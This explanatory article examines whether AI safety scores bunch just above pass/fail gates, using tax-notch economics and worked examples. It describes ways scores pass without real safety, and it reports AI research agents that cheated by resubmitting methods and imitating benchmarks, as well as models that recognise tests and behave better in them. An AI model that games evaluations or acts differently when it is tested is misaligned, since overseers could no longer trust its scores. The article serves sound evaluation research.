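# Bunching just above pass/fail thresholds when AI models are gated on safety scores

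## What is a safety gate, and what does bunching mean?

Companies test their AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before putting them to use. Some decisions then depend on whether a test result passes a fixed threshold, such as whether the company releases a model or a research team keeps a training method. Economists have studied similar thresholds in tax schedules, exams and regulation, and they often find that results pile up just on the rewarded side, a pattern they call bunching. Whether this also happens when AI models must meet a safety threshold is a newer question, with much less direct evidence.

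### Scores, gates and thresholds

A safety score is the measured result of a safety test. It is often a pass rate, the share of a model's responses to a set of test prompts that a grader (a person, a program or another model) marks as acceptable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the company's flagship model, uses a "safe completion rate", the share of cases where the model's response and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. Anthropic similarly reports harmless response rates on harmful requests for its Claude Opus 5 model.

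A safety score is different from how safe the model is in use. OpenAI built its test set around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. It also tested the model alone, without the filters and monitors that surround it in the finished product. A score of 90 on such a test therefore means that the model responded acceptably to 90% of a particular set of prompts, according to a particular grader, and not that one in ten real conversations goes wrong.

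A gate is a rule that lets a model or training method go forward only if its test results meet a condition. The threshold, or line, is the score that separates passing from failing. Plenty of safety testing involves no gate. Many of the results in the Astra card, for example, are comparisons with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a comparison by itself doesn't set a score that the new model has to reach.

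Gates occur in two places, and one is the decision to release a model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use the engineering term "go/no-go decisions" for choices such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a finished model. People can make such a decision using test results as one input among several, as Koessler and colleagues recommend while estimates of risk remain unreliable. Software can also make the decision automatically from the test results. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate of this kind for an application built on a language model. Each time programmers merge new code into the main version, the system runs the full test suite and computes five measures, including a safety pass rate with two thresholds. A build that falls somewhat short of 95% goes to a person for review, while a score below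 66.5% is treated as a sign that something is fundamentally broken and triggers a rollback.

Gates also occur inside training or research loops, where a program generates many candidates and automatically accepts or rejects each one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes such a loop, built from automated alignment researchers (AARs), which are AI agents that propose, run and score training methods for reducing a model's misbehaviour. Five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours on a single failing, such as deception or sycophancy. After each training run, a separate evaluator returns a safety score and a pass/fail verdict on general ability, based on three standard tests of knowledge, arithmetic reasoning and instruction-following. A method fails, whatever its safety score, if the trained model's 95% confidence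 interval on any test falls entirely below the untrained model's.

A check of this sort is a capability gate, which rejects a safety-trained model if its general abilities have fallen too far. Without one, an agent could raise the safety score by making the model useless, since a model that refuses every request will never comply with a harmful one. In this experiment, the only pass mark was on capability, and the agents tried to raise the safety score as high as they could.

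The two settings also differ in how many results they produce. Chen and colleagues put the number of methods scored for each winning result at roughly 150, while a company decides on a major release only occasionally. Bunching can only be seen across many results, so a loop can produce enough data to look for it within days, while a release process may take years.

Gates also differ in which side of the line counts as a pass. A floor gate requires a score at or above the line, which suits safety scores. A ceiling gate requires a score below the line, which suits scores for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems. Developers can use both together. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, recommends hard caps on catastrophic events and rule violations, along with minimum levels for the records needed for an audit.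 It recommends improving speed, cost and success rate only within those limits. For safety-critical uses, its rule of thumb is a catastrophic-event rate under 0.1% on a set of high-risk test scenarios.

A model that crosses a ceiling can still be released. Koessler and colleagues treat capability thresholds mainly as triggers for extra safety measures, and OpenAI released Astra, with stronger protections, after concluding that it had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. But staying below the ceiling is easier and less expensive, so the developer gains from a low score. Bunching at a ceiling gate therefore lies just below the line, rather than just above it as at a floor gate. One argument Koessler and colleagues list against thresholds on estimated risk is that they may create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

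### What bunching looks like

Bunching means that more results fall just on the passing side of a threshold than a smooth distribution would contain. Suppose a laboratory scores several hundred candidate models on a safety test with a pass mark of 90 and sorts the scores into one-point bins, so that the 90 bin holds scores from 90 up to but not including 91. The figures here are invented, and each block in the bars stands for about four candidates.

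| Score | Candidates recorded | | Smooth distribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 50 | █████████████ | 50 | 0 |
| 86 | 48 | ████████████ | 48 | 0 |
| 87 | 38 | ██████████ | 46 | −8 |
| 88 | 30 | ████████ | 44 | −14 |
| 89 | 16 | ████ | 42 | −26 |
| **90 (pass mark)** | 74 | ███████████████████ | 40 | +34 |
| 91 | 52 | █████████████ | 38 | +14 |
| 92 | 36 | █████████ | 36 | 0 |
| 93 | 34 | █████████ | 34 | 0 |
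| 94 | 32 | ████████ | 32 | 0 |

The surplus of 48 candidates on the passing side, 34 at 90 and 14 at 91, is the excess mass. The shortage of 48 candidates at 87, 88 and 89 is the missing mass. The two are equal here because the example moves only 48 candidates, from just below the line to just above it.

Real data are rarely this tidy. Some of the surplus at 90 may come from candidates that could have scored 95, which would create a second shortage further up the histogram. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of performance targets in the English National Health Service, point out that a target puts pressure on those who fall short of it but also gives those who comfortably exceed it a reason to let their performance slip back. A failing candidate may also disappear from the record if its developer abandons it, which leaves missing mass below the threshold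 with no matching excess above it.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody observes the "smooth distribution" column. It describes a world without the pass mark, so researchers have to estimate it. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021), a paper on statistical methods for tax data, explains that the size of the bunching is measured by comparing the recorded distribution with a counterfactual one, and that different assumptions about the counterfactual can change the result. It also notes that measurement error spreads the bunching over a range of values around the threshold instead of leaving it at a single point, which is one reason to expect a surplus at 91 as well as at 90. A single model that scores 90.4 is not evidence of bunching, because some models would score 90.4 even if the pass mark were 80.

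People bunch at what economists call a notch, a point where the reward jumps. A pass mark is a notch. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) gives an example from an American tax credit for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim 50% of up to $2,000 in deposits, but a couple with $30,001 could claim only 20%, so one extra dollar of income could cost them $600.

At a kink, by contrast, the reward per extra point changes but the reward itself does not jump. A graduated income tax has kinks at the edges of its brackets. Someone whose pay rises one dollar into a higher bracket pays the higher rate only on that dollar, a few cents more in tax than at the lower rate. *Bunching* (2016), a review of this research, defines a kink as a break in the slope of the set of options a person can choose from, and a notch as a break in its level.

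Notches and kinks leave different patterns near a threshold. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) examined tax records from Pakistan, where crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. They found large, sharp piles just below the cutoffs (the favoured side, as at a ceiling gate) and holes, or missing mass, just above them. Kinks give much weaker reasons to bunch, and when they do produce a pile, there is no hole beside it. At a gate with a single pass mark, the pattern to look for is therefore a pile with a hole next to it.

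Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law*, by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, takes this wording from a 1997 discussion of exam results. A cutoff concentrates the pressure to improve at one point. With a pass mark of 90, a gain from 89 to 90 changes the verdict, while a gain from 70 to 71 or from 96 to 97 does not.

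### Three things a pile can mean

The candidates in the excess mass may have got there in different ways. Some may have really improved, but only until they reached the threshold. For example, a developer sees a score of 87, trains the model on more examples of harmful requests and good responses to them, gets 90 on the next test and moves on to other work. The model is safer than it was, and the higher score accurately reflects the change.

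Others may be lucky. A model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt, and graders are not perfectly consistent, so a model that would average 89 over many runs will score 90 or more on some of them. If the developer's test happens to be one of those runs, the model passes.

The remaining possibility is manipulation, which means moving the recorded score across the pass threshold without a matching change in what the score should measure. Training a model on close imitations of the test questions is manipulation, even if no data is forged, when the model learns to handle those questions and little else.

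Chen and colleagues used a monitoring system to check 1,601 agent runs and excluded the 2.4% it flagged for cheating. Some agents had re-submitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from random variation in the scorer, and others had built training data to imitate the benchmark. Re-submission combines luck with manipulation, because each score varies by chance but the agent repeats the test until it gets a high one. These agents were trying to raise a safety score that had no pass mark, so the cases are evidence that AI agents will use such methods, but not that their results bunch.

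The shape of the histogram does not show how much of the bunching reflects real change. Kleven and Waseem faced the same kind of problem with Pakistani wage earners, who could get under a cutoff by earning less or by misreporting their earnings. They compared the taxable income that people declared with wage figures reported by third parties, which the taxpayers did not control and which are much harder to falsify, and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real.

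The reason a model passed matters to anyone relying on the result, such as a hospital choosing a model to answer patients' questions. If the model really improved, it meets the certified standard, but only just. If it passed by luck, it is slightly below the threshold, and repeating the test a few times would probably reveal this. If the score was manipulated, the model could fall short by any amount, and repeating the test may not help, because a model that has learned the test will keep passing it. Bevan and Hood describe the same problem for health officials who see that a hospital has met its target. The officials see the same number whether the hospital is doing well, has neglected whatever wasn't measured, has met the letter of the target while defeating its purpose, or has falsified the figures.

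## Why would an optimizer stop just above the line?

A gate with a single pass mark gives a developer a reason to raise a safety score to the threshold but not beyond it. If every extra point takes money, time or some of the model's ability, the developer does best to stop at the lowest passing score. Economists reason the same way about people near a tax threshold.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Many models face a floor gate at 90. Each model has a score s₀, the safety score its developer would choose if there were no gate, after weighing the downsides of safety against benefits such as satisfied customers. Moving the score from s₀ to s lowers the developer's payoff by 0.1(s − s₀)², and releasing the model raises it by 10. Because the distance is squared, each point lowers the payoff more than the one before, from 0.1 for the first point to 1.9 for the tenth.

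| Score with no gate (s₀) | Cost of reaching 90 | Value of release minus cost | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 19.6 | −9.6 | Leave it at 76 and give up on release |
| 80 | 10.0 | 0 | Either (counted here as moving to 90) |
| 82 | 6.4 | 3.6 | Raise it to 90 |
| 85 | 2.5 | 7.5 | Raise it to 90 |
| 89 | 0.1 | 9.9 | Raise it to 90 |
| 94 | 0 | 10.0 | Leave it at 94 |

Raising the model from 85 to 89 would cost 1.6 and earn nothing, because the model would still fail. Raising it to 90 costs 2.5 and earns the 10 that release is worth, while raising it to 92 would cost 4.9 and earn the same 10. So the developer stops at exactly 90, as does every other developer whose model starts between 80 and 90. Developers don't raise models that start below 80, because reaching 90 would cost more than release is worth, or models that start above 90, because they already pass.

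A developer will raise a model's score by at most the square root of the release value divided by the cost coefficient, which here is √(10/0.1), or 10 points. If release were worth 40 instead of 10, this limit would double to 20 points, and developers would raise models that started as low as 70. Suppose 40 models start at each whole-number score from 70 to 99. With release worth 10, developers raise every model that starts from 80 to 89 up to 90, leaving 440 models at 90 and none in that range.

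The effort that matters is the least a developer needs to raise the score. The example therefore works equally well whether that means making the model safer or only training it on imitations of the test questions.

### When the gate is the only reason for safety

In the example, the model that starts at 94 stays there because its developer had other reasons to want that score. A harsher case arises when the developer has no other reasons and simply wants the most capable model that will pass. In mathematical terms, the developer's problem is to

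maximize C(x) subject to S(x) ≥ τ,

where x stands for all the choices made in training, C is the model's capability, S is its safety score and τ (tau) is the threshold. The standard way to solve such a problem is to combine the goal and the constraint in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(x, λ) = C(x) + λ(S(x) − τ), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the price of the constraint, or roughly how much capability the developer would gain if the threshold dropped by one point. If C and S change smoothly with x, then at the best choice no small change in x raises L, and

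λ(S(x) − τ) = 0.

This condition, called complementary slackness, means that at least one of the two factors must be zero. If a slightly lower threshold would benefit the developer (λ > 0), the safety score is exactly at the threshold. If the score is above the threshold, then λ = 0, and lowering the threshold slightly would gain the developer nothing.

Suppose the highest capability a developer can get at a safety score S of 75 or more is 100 − 0.1(S − 75)². With no gate, the developer would choose a safety score of 75 and a capability of 100. With the threshold at 90, the best choice is a safety score of exactly 90 and a capability of 77.5, and λ is 3. A model with a safety score of 95 would have a capability of only 60. Its developer could let the safety score fall to 90 and gain 17.5 points of capability, and the model would still pass.

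If a developer can always trade a little safety for a little capability at scores above 90, then no score above 90 is best, because a slightly lower score would also pass and the model would be more capable. This holds even if the curves aren't smooth.

A model's score can therefore fall to the line as well as rise to it. This developer would place no value on safety even without the gate, and would then let the score fall all the way to 75. But a gate could also change the behavior of a company that used to aim for 95 because it worried about accidents. If that company now treats a pass as proof that the model is safe enough, it has the same reason to come down to 90, much as Bevan and Hood warned that successful hospitals might ease off.

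Manufacturers have treated tax rules in a similar way. Slemrod gives the example of Chile, which taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks. Manufacturers soon offered a redesigned panel truck with glass windows in place of the panels and upholstered seats in the back. In Indonesia, which taxed motorcycles lightly, they designed a three-wheeled motorcycle with long benches for up to eight passengers. Both vehicles were as much like a car as the rule allowed while still qualifying for the lower tax.

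*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends hard limits for AI agents, which work like the threshold τ. A developer who finds these limits burdensome and does only what they require will end up at the limits.

### When the argument fails

Developers usually place some value on safety beyond passing a test, but they go past the line only if an extra point of safety is worth more to them than λ. In the capability example, the last point of safety at the threshold lowers capability by 3 points. A developer who would give up 2 points of capability for another point of safety would choose a score of 85 without the gate, and so stops at 90 with it. A developer who would give up 4 points chooses 95.

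Lowering the cost of safety doesn't by itself remove bunching. If the cost in the first example fell from 0.1 to 0.001 per squared point, every model that started below 90 would still stop at exactly 90. There would be more bunching, because fewer developers would give up. Developers go past the line when the next point costs almost nothing and they have even a slight preference for a higher score, such as a wish to look better than a competitor. Improvements may also come in large steps. If adding one filter lifts a score from 85 to 97, and no lower-cost change would get it to 90, the developer ends up at 97.

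Safety can also help capability. A model that follows instructions more reliably might do better on both kinds of test. As long as raising the safety score also raises capability, a developer who cares only about capability will keep raising the score. If this is still true past a safety score of 90, λ is zero and the gate has no effect on the developer's choice.

The argument also assumes that a developer can choose a score precisely. Suppose instead that the score is equally likely to land anywhere within three points of the developer's target, and that the effort required depends on the target. A developer starting at 85 then does best to aim for 93, the lowest target that guarantees a pass, and the result lands between 90 and 96. Across many models, this produces a broad hump above the line instead of the spike at 90 that exact control would produce.

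An optimizer may also have only a few options to choose from. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Lockwood and colleagues, 2022) explains spread-out bunching in tax data with a model in which people choose from a sparse set of opportunities. A worker who wants to earn exactly the threshold amount may have only three job offers, none of which pays that amount. Similarly, a developer may have a dozen saved versions of a model, and the lowest passing score among them might be 92.4.

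### How strongly do tax notches pull?

Both examples assume that developers find the best choice and act on it. People often don't, and tax notches let researchers measure how often. Kleven and Waseem studied Pakistani tax records from 2006 to 2008, with about a million returns a year.

One of the notches in Pakistan's tax schedule was at 300,000 rupees for the self-employed. Someone earning exactly that amount paid 5% in tax and kept 285,000 rupees. Earning one more rupee raised the rate to 7.5% on the whole income, which added about 7,500 rupees to the tax bill. To get back to 285,000 rupees after tax, the person had to earn 308,108. Anyone between those two incomes could have kept more money by working less and earning only 300,000.

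Economists call this range a strictly dominated region because anyone who likes money and dislikes extra work would be better off moving to the threshold, however much they care about each. If everyone understood the tax schedule and could adjust their income freely, the region would be empty. People who remain in it are evidence of friction, meaning any expense, difficulty, ignorance or imprecision that keeps someone from moving to the better side of a line.

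To measure the friction, Kleven and Waseem compared the number of people in each dominated region with the number expected there if the distribution were smooth. About 90% of wage earners who would have been in these regions without the notch stayed in them, as did 50–80% of the self-employed. If only 10% of wage earners respond, bunching among them would be 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, times as large without the friction. By the same calculation, bunching among the self-employed would be two to five times as large.

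Later versions of the study support these figures. In the published article, *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem (2013) again conclude that most taxpayers in dominated regions did not respond. Waseem's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment* (2013), includes a chapter based on the joint paper, which extends the records to 2009 and gives the same overall ranges. At the notches Waseem examined most closely, between 51% and 86% of the self-employed stayed in the dominated region, so the multiplier at the notch with the highest share is about seven rather than five.

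One objection to a calculation like this is that people just above a threshold may have good reasons to be there, for example because a higher salary now leads to a better one later. That would matter most near the top of a dominated region, where the immediate loss is small. Waseem therefore repeated the estimate using only the lower half of each region and got almost the same answer (68% at the 300,000-rupee notch either way).

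Another possible explanation for the bunching is that the thresholds were round numbers, and people with poor records tend to report round incomes anyway. Almost 60% of the self-employed declared their income in whole thousands. Kleven and Waseem analysed the rest separately, and for the full population they compared each notch with similar round numbers where the tax didn't jump. Bunching remained in both cases. After a 2008 reform removed the notches for wage earners, bunching at their old thresholds almost disappeared.

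The multiplier also relies on the assumption that friction is as common further above the threshold as in the dominated region. It is probably more common further up, because people there gain less by moving, so a smaller obstacle is enough to stop them. Kleven and Waseem therefore treat the corrected estimate as a lower bound on how strongly people would respond without friction.

### Why people stayed on the wrong side

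Some of the friction came from jobs, which often have fixed hours and salaries. Wage earners can't easily ask an employer to pay them slightly less. The self-employed have more control over what they earn and report, and they bunched much more.

Misunderstanding was also part of the reason. Waseem found that the tax people had calculated didn't match the income they had declared on around 15–30% of returns in the dominated regions, compared with 5–10% of returns in the ranges just below the thresholds. Kleven and Waseem also found that people who had filed before were less likely to be just above a notch, but that people who had made this mistake once were more likely to repeat it. A self-employed person within 500 rupees above a notch in 2006 was 13 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar filers to be there in 2007, when the average chance was about 1%.

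Experience slowly reduced the friction. Waseem followed self-employed people who filed every year and did not report round thousands. The share of these filers in a dominated region fell from 4.3% in 2006 to 3.6% in 2009, while the share just below a threshold rose from 25.2% to 32.0%.

Most people who responded to the income notches landed close to their target. They were less accurate at another notch in the same tax system. People with both wages and self-employment income paid the lower wage-earner rates only if self-employment made up less than 50% of their total. Bunching at this notch was more spread out, and some people went well past the threshold. Others clustered at exactly 50%, which was on the high-tax side. Waseem suggests that they may have reported equal amounts because they didn't know the true split, or aimed for the threshold without knowing which rates applied there.

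### Large bunching from small responses

Kleven and Waseem found large piles at tax notches even though people responded only weakly to taxes in general. They measured responsiveness by an elasticity, the percentage change in a person's income when the share they keep of each extra rupee changes by 1%. The estimates were mostly about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed and even smaller for wage earners. They describe how people would behave without friction, so friction can't explain why they are small.

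A notch creates a strong incentive over a short range of income. At the 300,000-rupee notch, Waseem estimates that people who could adjust their income freely would reduce it to the threshold from as much as 27,500 rupees above, with an elasticity of about 0.11. With the same elasticity and no notch, raising the tax on each extra rupee from 5% to 7.5% would reduce an income of 300,000 rupees by only about 850 rupees.

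A person who earns 327,500 rupees instead of 300,000 pays about 9,560 rupees more in tax, which is 35% of the extra income, even though the official rate is 7.5%. Closer to the threshold, the extra tax is more than the extra income. Even people with an elasticity of zero, who wouldn't change their income in response to an ordinary tax rise, would leave this dominated region.

In the safety example, too, a steady reward of 0.2 for each extra point would lead a developer to raise a score by only one point, because the effort of gaining the next would outweigh the reward. The gate leads developers to raise some models' scores by 10 points. A developer whose model scores 89 effectively gets a reward of 10 for a single point. So if AI safety scores do bunch at a threshold, this won't mean that developers find safety easy to improve or respond strongly to smaller rewards.

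The exact elasticities are less certain than the bunching itself. In a later version of their paper, Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024) report simulations suggesting that, when there is friction, conventional methods can underestimate elasticities and make the estimates look more precise than they are.

A Pakistani taxpayer just above a tax notch could keep more money by earning less, which most people would want to do, but a developer has to put in work to raise a safety score. A model might score 89 because the developer made a mistake, or because the work needed to gain the last point outweighs the value of release. There is therefore no dominated region below a safety threshold, and an outsider can't measure friction by counting the models that remain there.

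### Does automated search face less friction?

If friction hides most of the bunching among taxpayers, a program that searches for AI training methods might produce sharper bunching. This is an inference from human behavior to software behavior, and any of its several premises could be wrong.

To stop just above the line, the program needs information about where the line is. Many taxpayers seem to have misunderstood their tax thresholds, but a program that receives a score and a verdict after every attempt can work out roughly where the line is, even if nobody tells it. The assumption that the program has this information is fairly safe for a research loop like the one Chen and colleagues built, but weaker if an outside organization runs the test once and reports only the final decision.

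The program must also be able to make changes without using too much computing time. It has no employer to negotiate with and doesn't get tired, but each attempt and each evaluation takes computing time. Suppose that in the capability example a training run produces a model with a safety score of 92. Its capability is 71.1, compared with 77.5 for a model at 90. Another run is worthwhile only if 6.4 points of capability are worth more than the run and the tests that follow it. That may well be true for a small model that takes an hour to train, but it may not be for a company's largest model, which may take months and tie up a large share of its computers. The developer may then release the larger model at 92.

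The argument also assumes that the program can control the score. A change to the training data or settings can move a safety score by more or less than expected. The tax evidence is mixed, since people hit an income threshold accurately but were much less precise with the split between two kinds of income.

However, a program that can try many candidates can land just above the line without precise control over their scores. It can produce models with scattered scores and keep the most capable one that passes. Suppose the line is at 90, capability falls steadily as the safety score rises, and passing scores are spread evenly at random between 90 and 100. The most capable passing candidate is then the one with the lowest score, which will be, on average, 10/(k + 1) points above the line if k candidates pass. With 4 passing candidates the gap is 2 points, and with 99 it is a tenth of a point.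 Random variation in the test can also help a candidate pass, especially if the program can repeat the test.

Imprecise training matters much less when evaluations are cheap, because a developer can test many models and select one that scores just above the line. When evaluations are expensive, imprecision and cost both remain problems. The case for sharp bunching is therefore strongest for loops that score hundreds of small models, and weak for a company that trains one flagship model and tests it a few times before release. That company may face as much friction as a wage earner with a fixed contract, although the Pakistani evidence suggests that even people who face a great deal of friction bunch visibly.

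Finally, the program's objective must not reward safety above the line. Software has no concern for reputation or unease about a narrow pass, so surplus safety matters to the optimization only if the objective includes it. Chen and colleagues did include safety in the objective. Because their only pass mark was on general ability, capability replaces safety as the constrained term in the Lagrangian. If raising safety lowers capability, the theory predicts that the agents will keep raising the safety score and let general ability fall to the lowest level that still passes.

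## How can a score pass when the model is no safer, and how would one tell?

A developer can get a passing score without making the model safer by rerunning the test, picking the best of many versions of the model, regrading failing responses or training on material that resembles the test. The model may also behave better in a test than in use. Some of these problems leave a cluster of scores just above the threshold, some show up only on a fresh test, and some are visible only in the record of what the developer ran.

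### Repeating a noisy test

Take a model that responds acceptably to 88% of all the prompts a test might contain. The line is at 90% and the test has 500 prompts, so the model needs 450 acceptable responses and gets 440 on average. If each prompt is an independent random draw, the standard error (the typical gap between a measured score and the true rate) is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 500) ≈ 0.0145,

or about 1.45 points. The exact chance of getting 450 or more, from the binomial distribution, is 9.3%.

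A developer who fails can draw another 500 prompts and try again. The chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.907¹⁰, or about 38%, so the model has a 62% chance of passing at least once. The usual shortcut, a normal approximation, puts the chance of passing at 8.4% for one try and 59% for ten.

This model's passing runs average 90.5%, and 79% of them score below 91%. If many developers with models like this one stop at their first pass and report only that run, the reported scores will pile up just above the 90% threshold, even though every model's true score is two points below it.

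Scores bunch just above a 90% threshold when developers rerun a test until the model passes and leave out the failures. If every developer ran the test once and reported the result, some models with a true rate of 88% would still pass and some with 92% would fail because of noise, but the histogram would stay smooth across the threshold. For a model with a true rate of 88% retested this way, the full log would show scores scattered around 88%, with the last a little over 90%.

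The 62% figure applies only if every try uses new prompts. Developers usually reuse the same test set, so the tries are not independent, because a model that fails a prompt once is likely to fail it again. If a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, it gets the same score every time, and ten tries give it no better chance of passing than one. With a reused random sample of prompts, the chance of at least one pass in ten tries is therefore between 9% and 62%, depending on how much the responses vary.

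Suppose the model always handles 430 of the prompts, always fails 50 and has an even chance on each of the other 20. It averages 440, but to reach 450 it must get all 20 uncertain prompts right, which happens about once in a million runs, so rerunning the test is very unlikely to produce a pass. But the developer might have drawn an easier set by chance, with 440 prompts the model always handles, 40 it always fails and 20 uncertain ones. The model would then pass 59% of the time, and rerunning the same prompts would seem to confirm the result. Only a test on new prompts would reveal that the pass came from a lucky draw.

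### Picking the best of many checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and can test each one. Say there are 20 checkpoints, all with a true rate of 88%, and each is tested on its own random set of 500 prompts. The probability that at least one passes is 86%, and the highest score averages about 90.6%. Testing each checkpoint once has the same effect here as testing one model 20 times. Real checkpoints from one training run resemble each other and are usually tested on the same prompts, so their errors are partly shared and the effect is smaller.

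Real checkpoints also differ in how safe they are, so the best score usually reflects some luck and some quality. How much of each depends on how widely the true rates vary. If both the true rates and the noise roughly follow normal curves, then

expected true rate = average + r × (score − average), with r = V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the true rates across checkpoints and E is the variance of the noise, here 1.45², or about 2.1. Suppose the true rates average 88 with a standard deviation of 1 point. Then r is 0.32, and a checkpoint that scored 91 has an expected true rate of only 89.0. If the standard deviation is 3 points instead, r is 0.81 and the expected true rate is 90.4.

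On a fresh test of the same kind, the expected score is the expected true rate. The checkpoint that scored 91 should fall by about 2 points in the first case and 0.6 in the second. This regression to the mean happens even if the developer did nothing improper, because a checkpoint picked for its high score tends to have been lucky. In the repeated-test example, where every model has a true rate of 88%, r is zero and a passing score of 90.5 falls back to 88. A drop much larger than the formula predicts suggests that something other than luck raised the first score.

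Retesting one model once provides little evidence. The model with a true rate of 88% passes a fresh 500-prompt test 9% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 90.5% fails it almost one time in three. Retesting a batch of models is far more informative. If 50 models that narrowly passed each take a fresh test, the standard error of their average score is only about 0.2 points, so a fall of 2.5 points would be unmistakable.

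### Re-marking only the near-failures

Correcting a grader's mistakes can make a score less accurate if only the failures are checked. Suppose a grader marks 500 responses, of which 440 are truly acceptable. It wrongly fails 10 acceptable responses and wrongly passes 10 unacceptable ones, so the mistakes cancel out and the recorded score is correct at 88%. The developer then reviews the 60 responses marked as failures and corrects the 10 mistakes among them. The score rises to 90%, enough for the model to pass. Every correction was right, but the score is now too high because nobody looked for the 10 mistakes among the passes.

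Re-marking responses takes time, so a developer has most reason to do it when it could change the verdict. With two extra points, a model that scored 80 would still fail, and a model that scored 92 already passes. Scores just below the threshold therefore rise while others stay the same, leaving fewer scores than expected just below it and more than expected just above. New York schools once re-marked exams in much this way.

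Re-marking only the models that narrowly fail does rescue some that failed by bad luck, as its defenders say, but it also passes more models that should have failed. Suppose the pass mark is 90 and marking errors shift each score at random, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Of 100 models with a true score of 89, about 16 will pass, and of 100 with a true score of 91, about 16 will fail. If the developer re-marks every failing model within three points of the pass mark and keeps the new score, only two or three of the better models still fail, but 29 of the worse ones pass. The total number of wrong results hardly changes, but nearly all of them are now passes for models that should have failed.

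### Training on the style of the test

Prompts in a safety test tend to resemble each other. They might all be short, direct requests for something harmful, while people using the finished model ask for the same things halfway through a long conversation or inside code. A developer can train the model on thousands of short, direct requests without copying any test prompts, and the model will get better at refusing requests of that kind.

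Suppose such requests make up all of the test but only 20% of the harmful requests the model gets in use. If training raises the rate of acceptable responses to them from 87% to 95% and changes nothing else, the test score rises by 8 points and the model passes comfortably. Its rate of acceptable responses across all harmful requests in use rises by only 1.6 points, so the test score greatly overstates the improvement in safety.

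Training can raise scores by teaching a model about tests in general. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, although their outputs gave no sign that they had detected a test.

New prompts in the same style won't expose this kind of training, because the model has learned the style. To expose it, new prompts have to differ from the original ones in the ways that real requests do. The best person to write them is someone who hasn't seen the training data.

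### When the model recognizes a test

A test prompt may also contain clues that it is a test, and a model may respond differently because of them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical example to show how much this could matter. A company will deploy a coding assistant only if it writes no insecure code in 1,000 tests, and it starts with even odds that the assistant is untrustworthy. If an untrustworthy assistant sabotages 1% of tasks at random, its chance of passing is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so a clean record lowers the odds that the assistant is untrustworthy to less than 1 in 20,000. But if an untrustworthy assistant can recognize tests and behaves well in all of them, it always passes, and a clean record leaves the odds even. One parallel the paper gives is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests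 and switched to a cleaner mode.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that the leading models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. They may partly be reacting to format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) scored open models on this task, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One version of Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 on a set that included real requests in benchmark format and test questions in casual wording.

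It is less clear whether recognizing a test makes a model look safer. The study that most directly suggests it does is Aranguri and Bloom's *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), published by the AI company Goodfire. It studies models that write out their reasoning before answering and sometimes remark that the user may be testing them. According to Heidari and colleagues, such remarks were associated with safer behaviour across several models, and in one, Kimi K2.5, they caused more refusals on FORTRESS, a set of harmful requests. Aranguri and Bloom traced the effect in Kimi to the remark itself by restarting the model's reasoning from just before and just after the remark.

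In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran a different model, Qwen3-32B, 500 times on each of the 55 FORTRESS prompts that drew the most remarks about testing.

| What the model wrote in its reasoning | Share of responses that refused |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a test | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its abilities | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its safety | 79.8% |

These are correlations, and a request that looks like a safety test may also look more harmful, so the model might refuse it for that reason alone. Giving each prompt equal weight narrows the gap between the first and last rows to 38.8% against 73.6%. The restart method didn't work on this model, because when Zhuang and Aranguri cut the reasoning off before the remark, Qwen wrote another of the same kind in 66% of the continuations. They also inserted remarks into reasoning that had none, but their paper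 is inconsistent about whether remarks about safety testing raised or lowered refusals.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied another open model, QwQ-32B. They identified the neurons whose activity changed most when the model remarked on being tested, and held 5,000 or more of them at their usual level. The remarks almost disappeared and refusals fell. But refusals also fell in responses that contained no remark, and the loss of the remarks explained only 4–10% of the decrease. About half came from the same neurons contributing directly to refusal. If refusals fall when an experiment suppresses test recognition, part of the decrease may therefore come from suppressing refusal itself.

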